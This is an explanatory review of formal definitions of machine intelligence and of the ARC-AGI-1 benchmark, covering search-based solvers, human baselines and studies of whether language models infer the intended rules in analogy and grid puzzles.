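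### Universal intelligence and tests for all minds

Legg and Hutter had already proposed a formal measure using the same mathematics. They condensed dozens of informal definitions into one sentence, in which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model, an agent chooses actions, and an environment responds with observations and rewards that add up to at most 1. The agent's universal intelligence is:

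Υ = sum over all computable environments of [2^(−K) × V]

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit in that program halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts twice as much as one with an 11-bit description.

Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it earns rewards only in chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A simple agent that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards scores higher, because almost every environment has some regularity that the table can capture.

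Chollet's formula would also give Deep Blue a low score, but for a different reason, which is that its chess knowledge was built in from the start. His measure and Legg and Hutter's would give different results for an imaginary machine that looks up correct actions for a huge range of environments in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter accept that this machine would be highly intelligent and say they don't care how it works inside. Chollet's formula would give it no credit for tasks already in its table.

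Legg and Hutter's view of efficiency is closer to Chollet's than it first appears. They call it "superfluous, or wrong" to include limits on resources in a definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller. This argument concerns computing resources, which Chollet's formula also leaves out. Learning speed affects Υ because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards. The main difference on efficiency is that only Chollet counts starting knowledge against a system.

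Chollet also treats simplicity differently from Legg and Hutter. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight so that agents do better, on average, if they follow Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. Chollet's generalisation difficulty is zero whenever the simplest program that fits the examples also passes the test. This is awkward for few-shot puzzles, because the rule the puzzle-maker intended is often the simplest one that fits.

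José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, has worked on measuring intelligence across species and machines since the 1990s. His C-Test uses letter series like those in IQ tests, but rates their difficulty by a computable measure of complexity that counts a program's running time as well as its length. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 because it interleaves two sequences, and the next letter is g. Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition that had produced a usable test, but they objected that the solver only predicts and never acts.

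In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed an interactive test to meet that objection. The test adjusts its difficulty to the test-taker. The examiner can stop at any time and still get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. The test is meant for any animal or machine, at any speed and any level of ability.

In *AI Evaluation* (2014), Hernández-Orallo distinguished testing what systems do from testing what they can learn to do. This is close to Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence. Chollet cites Hernández-Orallo's work repeatedly but rejects the aim of measuring all minds on one scale.

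*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) splits general intelligence into capability and generality. Capability reflects how much an agent can solve across the range of difficulty, and generality is how consistently it solves everything up to a given level. In the paper's example, two agents have the same average score of 62.5%. The more general agent solves the easy problems and then drops off sharply, while the other fails every problem of one kind, including easy ones.

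In experiments on letter-series problems, one human had higher generality but lower capability than a program written for such problems. The experiments measured skills the agents already had, so the results don't show how the agents got them. Generality in this sense is different from learning efficiency, and a system could have a lot of one and little of the other.

### Whether anyone can calculate it

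Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly because it depends on H, which can't be computed in general. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of H for all strings. Legg and Hutter faced the same objection and replied that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians have a good definition of a random sequence, for example, although no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random. Practical tests can approximate the definition, as Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to do for Υ. Uncomputability therefore limits the use of Chollet's definition but doesn't show that it is wrong.

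Gurevich's more damaging point is that generalisation difficulty depends on the choice of programming language. The shortest program for a string has different lengths in different languages. Theorists usually ignore this because the difference between any two languages never exceeds a fixed number of bits. But generalisation difficulty is a ratio, so adding the same number to its numerator and denominator changes it. If 1 bit of a 100-bit solution is missing, the difficulty is 0.01, but in a language that makes every program a million bits longer, it is almost 1.

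Nobody would choose such a language, but a modest difference also matters when solutions are short. With 50 extra bits, the same difficulty becomes 51 ÷ 150, or 0.34. This is a problem with the formula, but Gurevich thinks Chollet's approach doesn't depend on the formula. He likes the idea of efficiency in acquiring skills and regards the mathematics as inspiration.

For practical comparisons, Chollet recommended testing systems with similar priors on the same tasks, setting the same skill threshold, and seeing which needed less experience to reach that threshold. He acknowledged that ARC-AGI-1 didn't measure generalisation difficulty, and hoped to estimate it from how hard people found each task.

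### The choice of tasks and the human yardstick

Chollet acknowledges that the value of each task in his formula is a matter of choice. If one system learns languages efficiently and another learns spatial puzzles efficiently, which one is more intelligent depends on the values assigned to those tasks. One objection to the definition is therefore that a system has no single level of intelligence apart from a chosen set of tasks. Chollet accepts this and considers the search for an absolute scale mistaken.

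Legg and Hutter tried to avoid the choice by letting simplicity set the weights. They concede that changing the reference machine, their equivalent of the programming language, can change which of two agents scores higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their idea of judging performance across many environments but doesn't accept Occam's razor as grounds for the weights. So far, the mathematical approach has only moved the choice elsewhere.

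Chollet chooses human tasks and priors. He wants tests to assume only core knowledge, the small set of ideas about objects, goal-directed agents, numbers and geometry that some developmental psychologists believe people have from infancy. It would be unfair to give an English crossword to a machine that had never learned English, or to test people on multiplying ten-digit numbers. He admits that psychologists haven't settled exactly which knowledge is innate.

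Hernández-Orallo's *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) rejects this human-centred approach and treats living things as special cases in a wider theory. Legg and Hutter suspected that humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms on a universal scale, because so much of the brain specialises in processing input from human senses. Chollet agrees that people are specialised but defends the human-centred approach. If no mind is general in an absolute sense, he argues, researchers need a reference point, and human tasks are the only scope they can assess meaningfully at present.

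*On the universal definition of intelligence* criticises the efficiency definition as human-centred, while *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) adopts it and calls it non-anthropocentric. The formula supports the second reading, because nothing in it refers to people until someone fills in the values of the tasks. Chollet applies the definition with a human standard, but someone studying octopuses could use a different one.

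*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that tests built on Chollet's definition may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. The definition's scope can contain any tasks, so a test that includes only puzzles is a poor sample of it, even if the definition is sound.

### Competence without efficiency

For many purposes, what a system can do matters more than how it learned to do it. A hospital choosing software to read scans would want the most accurate program, even if it had needed a million training images. Chollet accepts this, since he treats skill as the measure when the task is known. The objection is stronger for a system that is competent at nearly everything. If developers had to train it on separate data for each skill, it could still score lower on Chollet's formula than a quick learner with few skills, although it would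 be far more useful and might have far greater effects on the world.

Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether the word "intelligence" should refer to efficiency alone, because people credit others both for learning fast and for knowing a lot. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* tested whether people consider an agent's program as well as its behaviour. Participants saw only one example of each agent's behaviour, so they had to use its program to judge how well it would do elsewhere. The program did affect their judgements, which supports Chollet's view that the process matters to people, but not his particular way of measuring it.

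Gurevich quotes a reply from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who asks which real-world phenomenon Chollet's model is supposed to describe. Chollet had already partly answered this by writing that his definition was meant to point research in a useful direction, not to be the only correct one. On that view, the definition should be judged by whether efficient learners do better on unforeseen tasks, which has to be tested empirically and can't be derived from the formula.

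### Pretraining and the ability to learn

Chollet's formula treats whatever a language model knows at the start of a new task as a prior, whether a programmer supplied it or the model learned it from its training text. Critics can object that this initial training, called pretraining, may also produce the ability to learn. Lake and Baroni later gave a small-scale example in which practice on many tasks taught a network to work out the meanings of new words. Evolution arguably did something similar for people, and nobody adjusts children's test scores for that.

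Chollet's paper predates GPT-3, but it contains a partial reply. He separates knowledge about the world from what he calls meta-learning priors, which govern how a mind learns. He writes that tests should control for the knowledge, but that the meta-learning priors are part of intelligence itself. He also argues that evolution can't have given people much specific knowledge, because natural selection passes on information slowly and only about features of the world that stay the same for a very long time. He leaves open the possibility that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalise strongly, but researchers would have to show this by measuring generalisation and not just skill.

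The formula doesn't make this separation. P counts everything in the starting system that shortens the solution, including general ideas that help with many tasks. Suppose pretraining gives the quick learner a good grasp of symmetry, which supplies another 30 bits of the solution. P rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the system needs only 50 bits of experience instead of 80. If the missing part of the solution shrinks from 40 bits to 25, the system's intelligence on the task falls from 0.40 to 0.25, even though it learns from less data.

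Whether that result is right depends on whether an idea like symmetry counts as knowledge or as part of the ability to learn. Chollet concedes that the boundary is subjective. Anyone who thinks intelligence largely consists of having good general ideas should reject the formula on this point, though they could keep the verbal definition by counting only task-specific knowledge as priors. This is the most fundamental of the objections here, because it concerns what the definition is supposed to measure.

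In practice, to determine how much a particular model's performance depends on pretraining, researchers would need to know what was in the training text and how much of it helped with the task. Hiding the test items only partly makes up for not knowing this, because a task that is new to the developers may still resemble something in that text.

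## ARC-AGI-1 and the years of hand-written program search, 2019 to 2023

Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1, which he first called ARC, to control for experience and priors. Every solver gets the same few examples of each task, and the tasks should need only core knowledge. He also kept some tasks secret from developers.

### The format of the test

A task consists of a few example pairs, 3.3 on average, and usually one test input. Each pair shows an input grid and the output grid that a hidden rule produces from it. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver must work out the rule and construct the output for the test input, including its height and width. It gets three attempts and is told only whether each was right. A single wrong cell makes an answer wrong, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

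Guessing is hopeless because there are 10^900 possible answers, one for each way to colour a full-sized grid (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024, *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*).

Chollet published 400 training tasks and 400 harder evaluation tasks, and *On the Measure of Intelligence* mentions another 200 that he kept private. The competitions from 2020 to 2024 all used the same 100 hidden tasks. Solvers can practice on the training tasks but can't simply reuse their rules, because every task is supposed to have its own rule.

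The core knowledge comes in four groups:

- **Objects:** cells that touch or share a colour can form an object, which persists when noise or another object partly covers it, and which can push or block others.
- **Goals:** some outputs look like the result of a purposeful process, such as a line taking the shortest way through a maze.
- **Numbers:** the solver may have to count, compare or sort, with quantities up to about ten.
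- **Geometry:** tasks use symmetry, rotation, scaling, and the difference between inside and outside.

The puzzles in PGM and RAVEN were generated by program, but Chollet avoided this for most ARC tasks. He argued that if one program had generated all the tasks, a developer could solve them all by working out how that program worked.

### One task, two rules

The following task is invented, but Chollet's paper includes a real one based on the same idea. R is a red cell, B is a blue cell and a dot is a black cell.

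```
Example 1
. . . . .        . . . . .
R . . B .   →    . . R B .
. . . . .        . . . . .
```

Example 2
. R . . B .        . . . R B .
. R . . B .   →    . . . R B .
. . . . . .        . . . . . .

Test
. . . . . . .
R . . . . B .   →    ?
R . . . . B .
```

In both examples, the red object moves to the right and the blue one stays where it is. One rule that fits is "move red two cells to the right". Another is "move red to the right until it touches blue". The examples can't separate these rules, because the gap happens to be two cells wide both times. In the test the gap is four cells wide, so the rules give different answers:

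```
Two cells           Until it touches
. . . . . . .       . . . . . . .
. . R . . B .       . . . . R B .
. . R . . B .       . . . . R B .
```

Most people would probably choose the second answer, because the blue object has no purpose under the first rule. That preference comes from the solver's knowledge of objects and contact, since nothing in the grids states it. Chollet allowed three attempts partly because some tasks are slightly ambiguous, so a solver that thought of both rules could submit both answers.

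### How well people do

Chollet had little evidence in 2019 that people could do the test. Three people with high IQs worked separately, and at least one of them solved each task. In a later study by other researchers, people solved an average of 83.8% of the tasks, but the study used only 40 of the easier training tasks.

The best human data come from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), a study that tested 1,729 people across all 800 public tasks. The researchers recruited participants through Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk and gave most of them five randomly chosen tasks, so an average of ten to twelve people tried each task.

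| | Training tasks | Public evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on the first attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Average success within two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Average success within three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Tasks that at least one person solved | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Someone solved nearly every task, but an average person failed an evaluation task more than a third of the time, even with three attempts. Both figures can be true because if each person has only a 30% chance of solving a task, the chance that at least one of ten people solves it is 97%. For the same reason, the ten tasks that nobody solved aren't necessarily impossible, as LeGris and colleagues point out.

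People also varied widely. About a third of those given evaluation tasks solved every one they tried, and about a sixth solved none. No participant tried close to all 400 tasks, so we can't tell from the study what one person would score on the full set. ARC Prize has reported that two people who tried the hidden tasks scored 97% and 98%.

The averages may understate what people can do when they try hard. Participants earned $10, with a possible $1 bonus. Of the 946 people in the evaluation group, 242 had incomplete data, mostly because they dropped out. LeGris and colleagues calculated that the evaluation average would be 55.9% if the dropouts had failed all their remaining tasks and 68.9% if they had solved them all.

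Estimates of how long people take on the tasks also differ enough to matter when comparing human and machine efficiency. LeGris and colleagues recorded over four minutes per attempt on training tasks and over six on evaluation tasks, including the time needed to draw the answer. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an average of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task.

### Explaining a task in words

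In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (2021), Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues studied whether people could explain the rules to each other. A describer saw the examples and wrote instructions. A builder then had to draw the output after seeing only the instructions and a new input. For the invented task above, a describer might write "slide the red shape to the right until it bumps into the blue one".

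With 323 participants, the researchers collected at least one working set of instructions for each of 354 tasks out of 400, or 88%. This figure also counts a task if any attempt succeeded, and builders drew the right output only about half the time. Describers could also read earlier successful instructions for the same task.

The wording of the instructions is more informative than the success rate. About half of the phrases the researchers labelled referred to objects. Describers used a wide range of concepts and spent about as much effort on saying what to look for and how to check the result as on the steps themselves. They could write "bump into" and rely on the reader to know what it meant, but a programmer has to think of such an operation before seeing the task and define it exactly.

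### The 2020 competition

The first ARC competition ran for three months in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. It offered $20,000 in prizes and drew 913 teams. Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark* reports that the organisers were confident nobody would solve even 20 of the 100 hidden tasks. Johan Sokrates Wind, competing as Icecuber, won with a score of 20.6%.

His program used no machine learning. It roughly followed an approach outlined in Chollet's paper: writing a library of basic operations, combining them into many candidate programs, keeping those that reproduce the example outputs, and submitting the three most promising answers. Wind's library had 42 functions for changing a grid, such as cropping it, filling in shapes or erasing a colour. The total was 142 when variants were counted separately, such as one for each colour to erase.

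Bober-Irizar and Banerjee describe how the program worked:

1. It applied each operation to all the task's inputs at once, including the test input, and stored the results.
2. It applied the operations again to those results, in chains of up to four. If two chains gave identical grids, it stored only one copy, so rotating a grid by 180 degrees twice led back to the original and no further.
3. It looked for stored results that matched all the example outputs. The matching answer to the test was already in storage.
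4. If nothing matched, it tried to build the outputs by laying several stored grids on top of each other, with black as transparent.
5. It ranked the solutions by complexity and submitted the top three.

Suppose a much smaller library has only three operations: "keep only red", "keep only blue" and "shift everything one cell to the right". No chain of these operations produces the example outputs in the invented task, because shifting the whole grid also moves the blue object. The chain "keep only red, shift, shift" puts the red object in the right place but loses the blue one, which "keep only blue" can supply. Laying one of the resulting grids over the other reproduces both example outputs but gives the wrong answer to the test.

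If the library also had the operation "slide red to the right until something blocks it", the search would find the intended rule in one step, and a ranking that favours simple solutions would put it first. So the program's success depends largely on whether its developer wrote the right operation in advance.

This kind of mistake also happened on real tasks. Xu, Khalil and Sanner (2022), in *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, ran Wind's program on 160 public tasks about objects, counting only its first-choice answer. The program reproduced all the examples in 79 tasks, but their breakdown by task type implies that it got the test wrong in at least 20 of those.

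### Why the search becomes too expensive

With 142 operations, there are about 20,000 chains of two steps, 2.9 million of three and 407 million of four. A fifth step would bring the number to 58 billion. Removing duplicates helped a great deal, but Wind's program still stored up to 10 million candidates for a task. Adding operations to cover more kinds of task also makes the search much larger, because doubling the library multiplies the number of four-step chains by 16.

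Wind limited the computation by using only operations that take a single grid. An operation that combines two grids could apply to any pair of results, and 10 million results make 100 trillion ordered pairs. His program therefore combined grids only at the end, when it could look for pieces that filled the gaps in a particular output.

Xu and colleagues tried to search more selectively with a program called ARGA, which treats a grid as a set of objects and the relations between them, and uses the examples to rule out whole classes of operations. In the invented task, the blue object never moves, so ARGA could discard every operation that moves it. ARGA solved 57 of the 160 object tasks and Wind's program solved 64, but ARGA examined only about 7,500 candidates per solved task, compared with about 2.25 million for Wind's program. ARGA was not a good general solver, though. It solved 59 of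 the 800 public tasks, while Wind's program solved 369.

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee adapted DreamCoder, a system in which a neural network learns which operations are likely to help with a task. The network nearly doubled the number of training tasks that the system could solve in a fixed time. But even after trying 3.1 billion programs, the system solved only 88 of the 800 tasks.

Hand-written search remained the dominant approach for about three years. The Swiss organisation Lab42 ran two further competitions, the ARCathons, in 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes. *Don’t throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) describes continuing to train a neural network on the examples of each new task, a method that helped win the second ARCathon. Progress was slow, and the best scores were still about 34% in early 2024.

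### What the search programs' scores measured

Wind's program was a clear case of what Chollet had warned about, because much of the intelligence was in its developer. According to Xu and colleagues, Wind first solved 200 tasks by hand and built his library from the results. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee add that 100 of his hand-written solutions were for tasks in the public evaluation set, which would help explain why his program did much better there than on the hidden tasks:

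- 209 of 400 training tasks (52%)
- 160 of 400 public evaluation tasks (40%)
- 20.6% on the hidden set

The hidden tasks were new to Wind, so the last figure shows some generalisation, but most of it came from his own analysis of the public tasks. The figure is also evidence against the statement in *ARC-AGI-3* that no prior knowledge or learned heuristics help with ARC-AGI-1. A library based on the public tasks would have been little use if the hidden tasks had shared nothing with them.

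Chollet had warned in his paper that the tasks might overlap in ways that allowed shortcuts, and he planned to use competitions to find them. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), Chollet, Knoop and colleagues reported that 49% of the hidden tasks in the 2020 contest had been solved by at least one entry, mostly through variations of brute-force search. They concluded that nearly half the set might be solvable with enough computing power and little of the reasoning they wanted to measure.

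Like the human figures, the 49% needs careful interpretation, because it combines the successes of hundreds of teams, each with several guesses. No single program came close to it. Some tasks may have been solved by a lucky guess or by an operation that only one team had thought of. The figure is good evidence that search could solve many individual tasks, but not that a search using a practical amount of computation could have solved half the test.

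The hidden set also had only 100 tasks, so a program able to solve 20% of such tasks in general could easily score anywhere from 12% to 28% on a random set of that size. Weights & Biases complained that in 2020 all 100 tasks counted towards the public leaderboard, with none held back for the final ranking. Reusing the tasks made this worse. Chollet and colleagues estimate that participants in four competitions received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 tasks. A team that added one operation and saw its score rise from 20 to 21 could infer that a hidden task probably needed that operation. Over many submissions, a program could become adapted to these particular tasks without anyone seeing them.

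Chollet and colleagues also acknowledged that the public evaluation tasks seemed easier than the hidden ones, so public scores were a poor guide to hidden scores. They acknowledged too that they had no proper human baseline for the hidden set. Chollet had already said in 2019 that nobody had shown that scores on the test predicted success at anything else.

ARC Prize responded mainly by replacing the test. Its staff began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021. They tried to exclude tasks that brute force could solve, tested hundreds of people on the tasks, and matched the difficulty of the public and hidden sets. In 2024, ARC Prize also added a semi-private set to ARC-AGI-1. The 2020 winner scored 17% on that set and 1.6% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2. Hand-written solvers now serve mostly as a baseline. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) treats them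 as a reminder that search can make up for weak learned knowledge.

Researchers disagreed about whether bigger libraries could have gone much further. Acquaviva and colleagues saw the fixed library as a "single point of failure", and *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which introduced a later set of tasks in the same format, expressed doubt that even a much larger number of operations would bring such programs near human performance. Chollet, by contrast, thought it was critical to progress in AI to find a library that could express every possible ARC task, though nobody produced one in these years.

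### The first language models on ARC

Language models offered a way to avoid writing a library. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee turned each grid into rows of digits, one digit per colour, and gave the models the examples and the test input as text. For a second set of results, they rotated the grids or swapped rows with columns, and allowed three guesses. Changing the orientation can help because horizontal neighbours are next to each other in the text, while vertical neighbours are a whole row apart.

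GPT-3 Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, solved three of the 800 tasks on its first attempt. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, solved 74. The table shows how many tasks several systems solved with three guesses:

| System | Training tasks (of 400) | Public evaluation tasks (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Curie | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40 | 13 |
| GPT-4 | 85 | 32 |
| DreamCoder | 70 | 18 |
| 2020 Kaggle winner | 209 | 160 |
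| Kaggle winner, DreamCoder and GPT-4 combined | 228 | 161 |

The models were improving, but GPT-4 still solved only 8% of the evaluation tasks, compared with 64.2% for the average person in H-ARC. Even that score may overstate its ability, because its training data could have included the public tasks. On the other hand, the models had to read a visual puzzle as a string of digits, and they answered without first writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 gave a grid of the right size in 567 of the 800 tasks, but the right size alone earned no credit.

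Scale alone did not seem to be bringing ARC scores up to human level quickly. According to Chollet and colleagues, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best scores stayed far below that level.

GPT-4 and DreamCoder solved similar numbers of training tasks, but mostly different ones. GPT-4 solved only 37% of the tasks DreamCoder solved, whereas the Kaggle winner solved 94% of them. GPT-4 was evidently not just a weaker version of the search programs. However, it produced no readable program, so no one could tell from a correct grid which rule, if any, it had found.

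## Whether language models find the intended rule, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have tried to determine whether language models that solve analogy or grid puzzles have found the rule a person would find, because a correct answer alone often can't show this. Some changed the puzzles' surface features in ways that shouldn't affect anyone who knew the rule, and others asked the models to state the rule.

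### GPT-3 and the students

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023) compared GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on the same analogy problems. One set, the Digit Matrices, followed the rules of Raven's matrices but used digits so that a model without vision could read it. In a simple item, the rows are "2 5 6", "5 6 2" and "6 2 _", and the answer is 5. The researchers wrote these problems from scratch, so GPT-3 could not have memorised them.

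GPT-3 beat the average of 40 students on every type of matrix problem, whether it wrote its own answer or chose from a list, though the best student got everything right. On letter-string problems like Copycat's, its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times those of 57 students, which would mean a success rate of about 64% on a problem that students solve half the time. The letter-string problems that were hard for students also tended to be hard for GPT-3. Webb and colleagues concluded that the model had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without being directly trained to do so.

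### Scrambled alphabets

The ordinary alphabet appears throughout a language model's training text, so a model might continue "i j k" without any general idea of what "next" means. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested this by shuffling the alphabet and printing the new order above each problem, and also tried larger steps between letters. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) report in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that GPT-3 did substantially worse than people on all but one type of problem. They then ran a larger test.

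Lewis and Mitchell moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. In one of their alphabets, e and m change places, so if "a b c d" becomes "a b c m", "i j k l" should become "i j k e". A solver who uses the usual alphabet will answer "i j k m". They gave 263 people 14 problems each, and gave the same problems to three OpenAI models. The table averages the scores over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one. The added differences are features such as doubled letters or reversed order, and the solver has to find the rule despite them.

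| Added differences between example and problem | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 49% | 35% | 45% |
| One | 36% | 33% | 18% | 27% |
| Two | 32% | 19% | 13% | 22% |
| Three | 26% | 16% | 8% | 20% |

On the simplest problems, people did about as well with a strange alphabet as with the usual one, while the models' scores fell. The harder problems are less informative, because people did badly on them with any alphabet.

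Lewis and Mitchell also altered the Digit Matrices. Replacing the digits with symbols had little effect on scores. But when they moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random cell, GPT-4's score dropped from 81% to 48%, while people's went from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine checks. When the blank is in the last cell, the answer is the next item in the text, which is what a language model learns to predict. This may be why GPT-4 did better with the original layout.

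In a third test, the solver had to say which of two stories was more like a given one. GPT-4 got all 18 right when the correct story came first and 13 (72%) when it came second. People scored 78% in either order.

### Whether counting was the problem

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) suggested instead that a model might understand the analogy but give the wrong letter because it miscounts. Language models count badly, and a shuffled alphabet requires them to find a letter's position in an unfamiliar list.

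One test used Hodel and West's alphabet, which begins x y l k w b f z t and later contains the run j r q a h v g m. In one problem, "q a h v" becomes "q a h m", and the solver must change "k w b f" in the same way. The answer is "k w b t", because m is two places after v and t is two places after f. A version of GPT-4 that could run code solved this without being told to use code or that position mattered. It wrote a short program to number the letters, found that the last letter had moved forward two places, and did the same to f.

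With code, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 problems with a step of one and 30 of 60 with a step of two. Webb and colleagues found that neither result differed significantly from that of the roughly 100 people who tried each kind of problem. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people. Its performance with code was nearly the same on a new alphabet, so it had not simply memorised the published problems.

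Lewis and Mitchell replied that a solver doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter of a list to see which letter follows it. In their own checks, GPT-4 was always right when simply asked for the next letter in an altered alphabet, and it named the previous letter correctly at least 97% of the time. Difficulty with counting is therefore a weak explanation for failures with a step of one, but it is more plausible for a step of two, where the solver has to measure a gap.

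GPT-4 did better with code than without it, but the improvement could have come from either the code or longer reasoning. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote out long reasoning. Even with code, GPT-4 failed all 20 problems in which it had to replace a misplaced letter, though 16 of those wrong answers followed another rule that fitted the example.

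Newer models have largely made this dispute obsolete. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) ran the scrambled-alphabet test on five recent models, with 600 problems for each step size. They cite a score of 51.5% for the earlier study's human participants on problems with a step of two.

| Model | Step of one | Step of two |
|---|---|---|
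| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

The failures of 2023 were evidently not a fixed limit of language models. The evidence that GPT-5.4 handles any new ordering is less complete, because Long and colleagues used only one alphabet, from an already public benchmark. Misplaced letters still often caused errors. With a step of two, Kimi-K3 solved 48% of those problems and Qwen3.8-27B solved 3%. The marking accepted only the intended answer, so some of these errors may again have followed a different valid rule.

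### One concept in many puzzles

Grid puzzles raise the same doubt, because a solver can get one puzzle about "top and bottom" right without having the concept. *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022) tested the program that came second in the 2020 Kaggle contest. The program had solved one task about the colour of the topmost stripe and another about moving objects to a red boundary. It scored 29% on new variations of the first idea and 8% on new variations of the second.

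*The ConceptARC Benchmark*, by Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, extended this method to 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "same and different" and "count". Each concept has ten hand-made puzzles with three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 grids. The designers kept the puzzles easy for people and varied everything within a group except the concept, so a solver who grasps "inside" should solve most of the puzzles in that group.

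People got 73% of the grids right on their first attempt. In 2023, they were well ahead of both the specialised ARC programs and the language models. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) also reported that GPT-4 was far behind people, and that its image-reading version did substantially worse than the text-only version. Two years later, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 77% on the tasks in text form, slightly above the human average.

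### Asking models for their rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues checked whether o3 had reached that score by using the concepts. They gave ConceptARC to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for a rule in words along with each grid. The models received the puzzles either as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, or as images. They then classified each rule as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong.

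In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude gave the intended rule, which was to remove "the topmost and bottommost colored regions". Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted the examples, but the digits are arbitrary labels, and it gave the wrong grid for the test. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle, but Claude got the right grid with a rule about how often each digit occurred.

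When the models read text and could use code, o3 gave an unintended rule for 21% of its correct grids and a wrong rule for 6%. Gemini's figures were 20% and 8%, and Claude's were 10% and 9%. For people, the figures were 4% and 5%, leaving out the 19% of human rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. The models gave unintended rules more often than people did, but they gave the intended rule for most of their correct grids.

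Models also stated the right rule and then drew the wrong grid. Combining the researchers' percentages for correct and incorrect grids gives the share of all 480 items on which each model stated the intended rule:

| Model, with code | Correct grid, text | Intended rule, text | Correct grid, images | Intended rule, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 57% | 29% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 46% | 6% | 24% |
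| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 57% | 7% | 14% |

On text, o3's grid score was about 20 points higher than Claude's, but the two models stated the intended rule equally often. Part of Claude's shortfall came from formatting errors, and accepting correct grids in the wrong format would raise its score to 59%.

When the tasks were given as images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. They often misread the size of a grid or the position of an object, and even o3 did so in about half of its answers. A low score on image tasks therefore reflects errors in reading the grid as much as errors in reasoning.

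The size of the answer also matters. On text puzzles that require removing stray cells and copying out the rest of a large grid, o3 scored 47% and people scored 89%. On counting puzzles, which usually have very small answers, o3 scored 80% and people scored 61%.

### What a stated rule can show

A model's stated rule is useful evidence only if it is related to how the model got its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the model's own grid in over 90% of cases, including cases where both were wrong, so the models probably weren't writing plausible rules unrelated to their grids. This doesn't prove that the rule came first, because a model could work out a grid in some other way and then describe what it had done.

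*Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) tested models on puzzles that required working out language rules from a few pairs of phrases. Models often gave worse answers when asked to write down a rule and refine it than when simply asked for the answer. The researchers attribute this to subtle details being lost when a rule is put into words. A model's stated rule could therefore be cruder than whatever it used to reach its answer.

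A model's rule for a given puzzle can also change from run to run. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the items three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases, although the overall percentages hardly changed. Classifying the rules also involves some judgement, and pairs of raters agreed on 85% of a sample. The figures therefore describe a model's general tendencies better than how it solved any one puzzle.

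Another weakness of the comparison with people is that they saw coloured pictures while the models read digits. People given rows of digits might also notice that the larger number always wins, but nobody has tested this.

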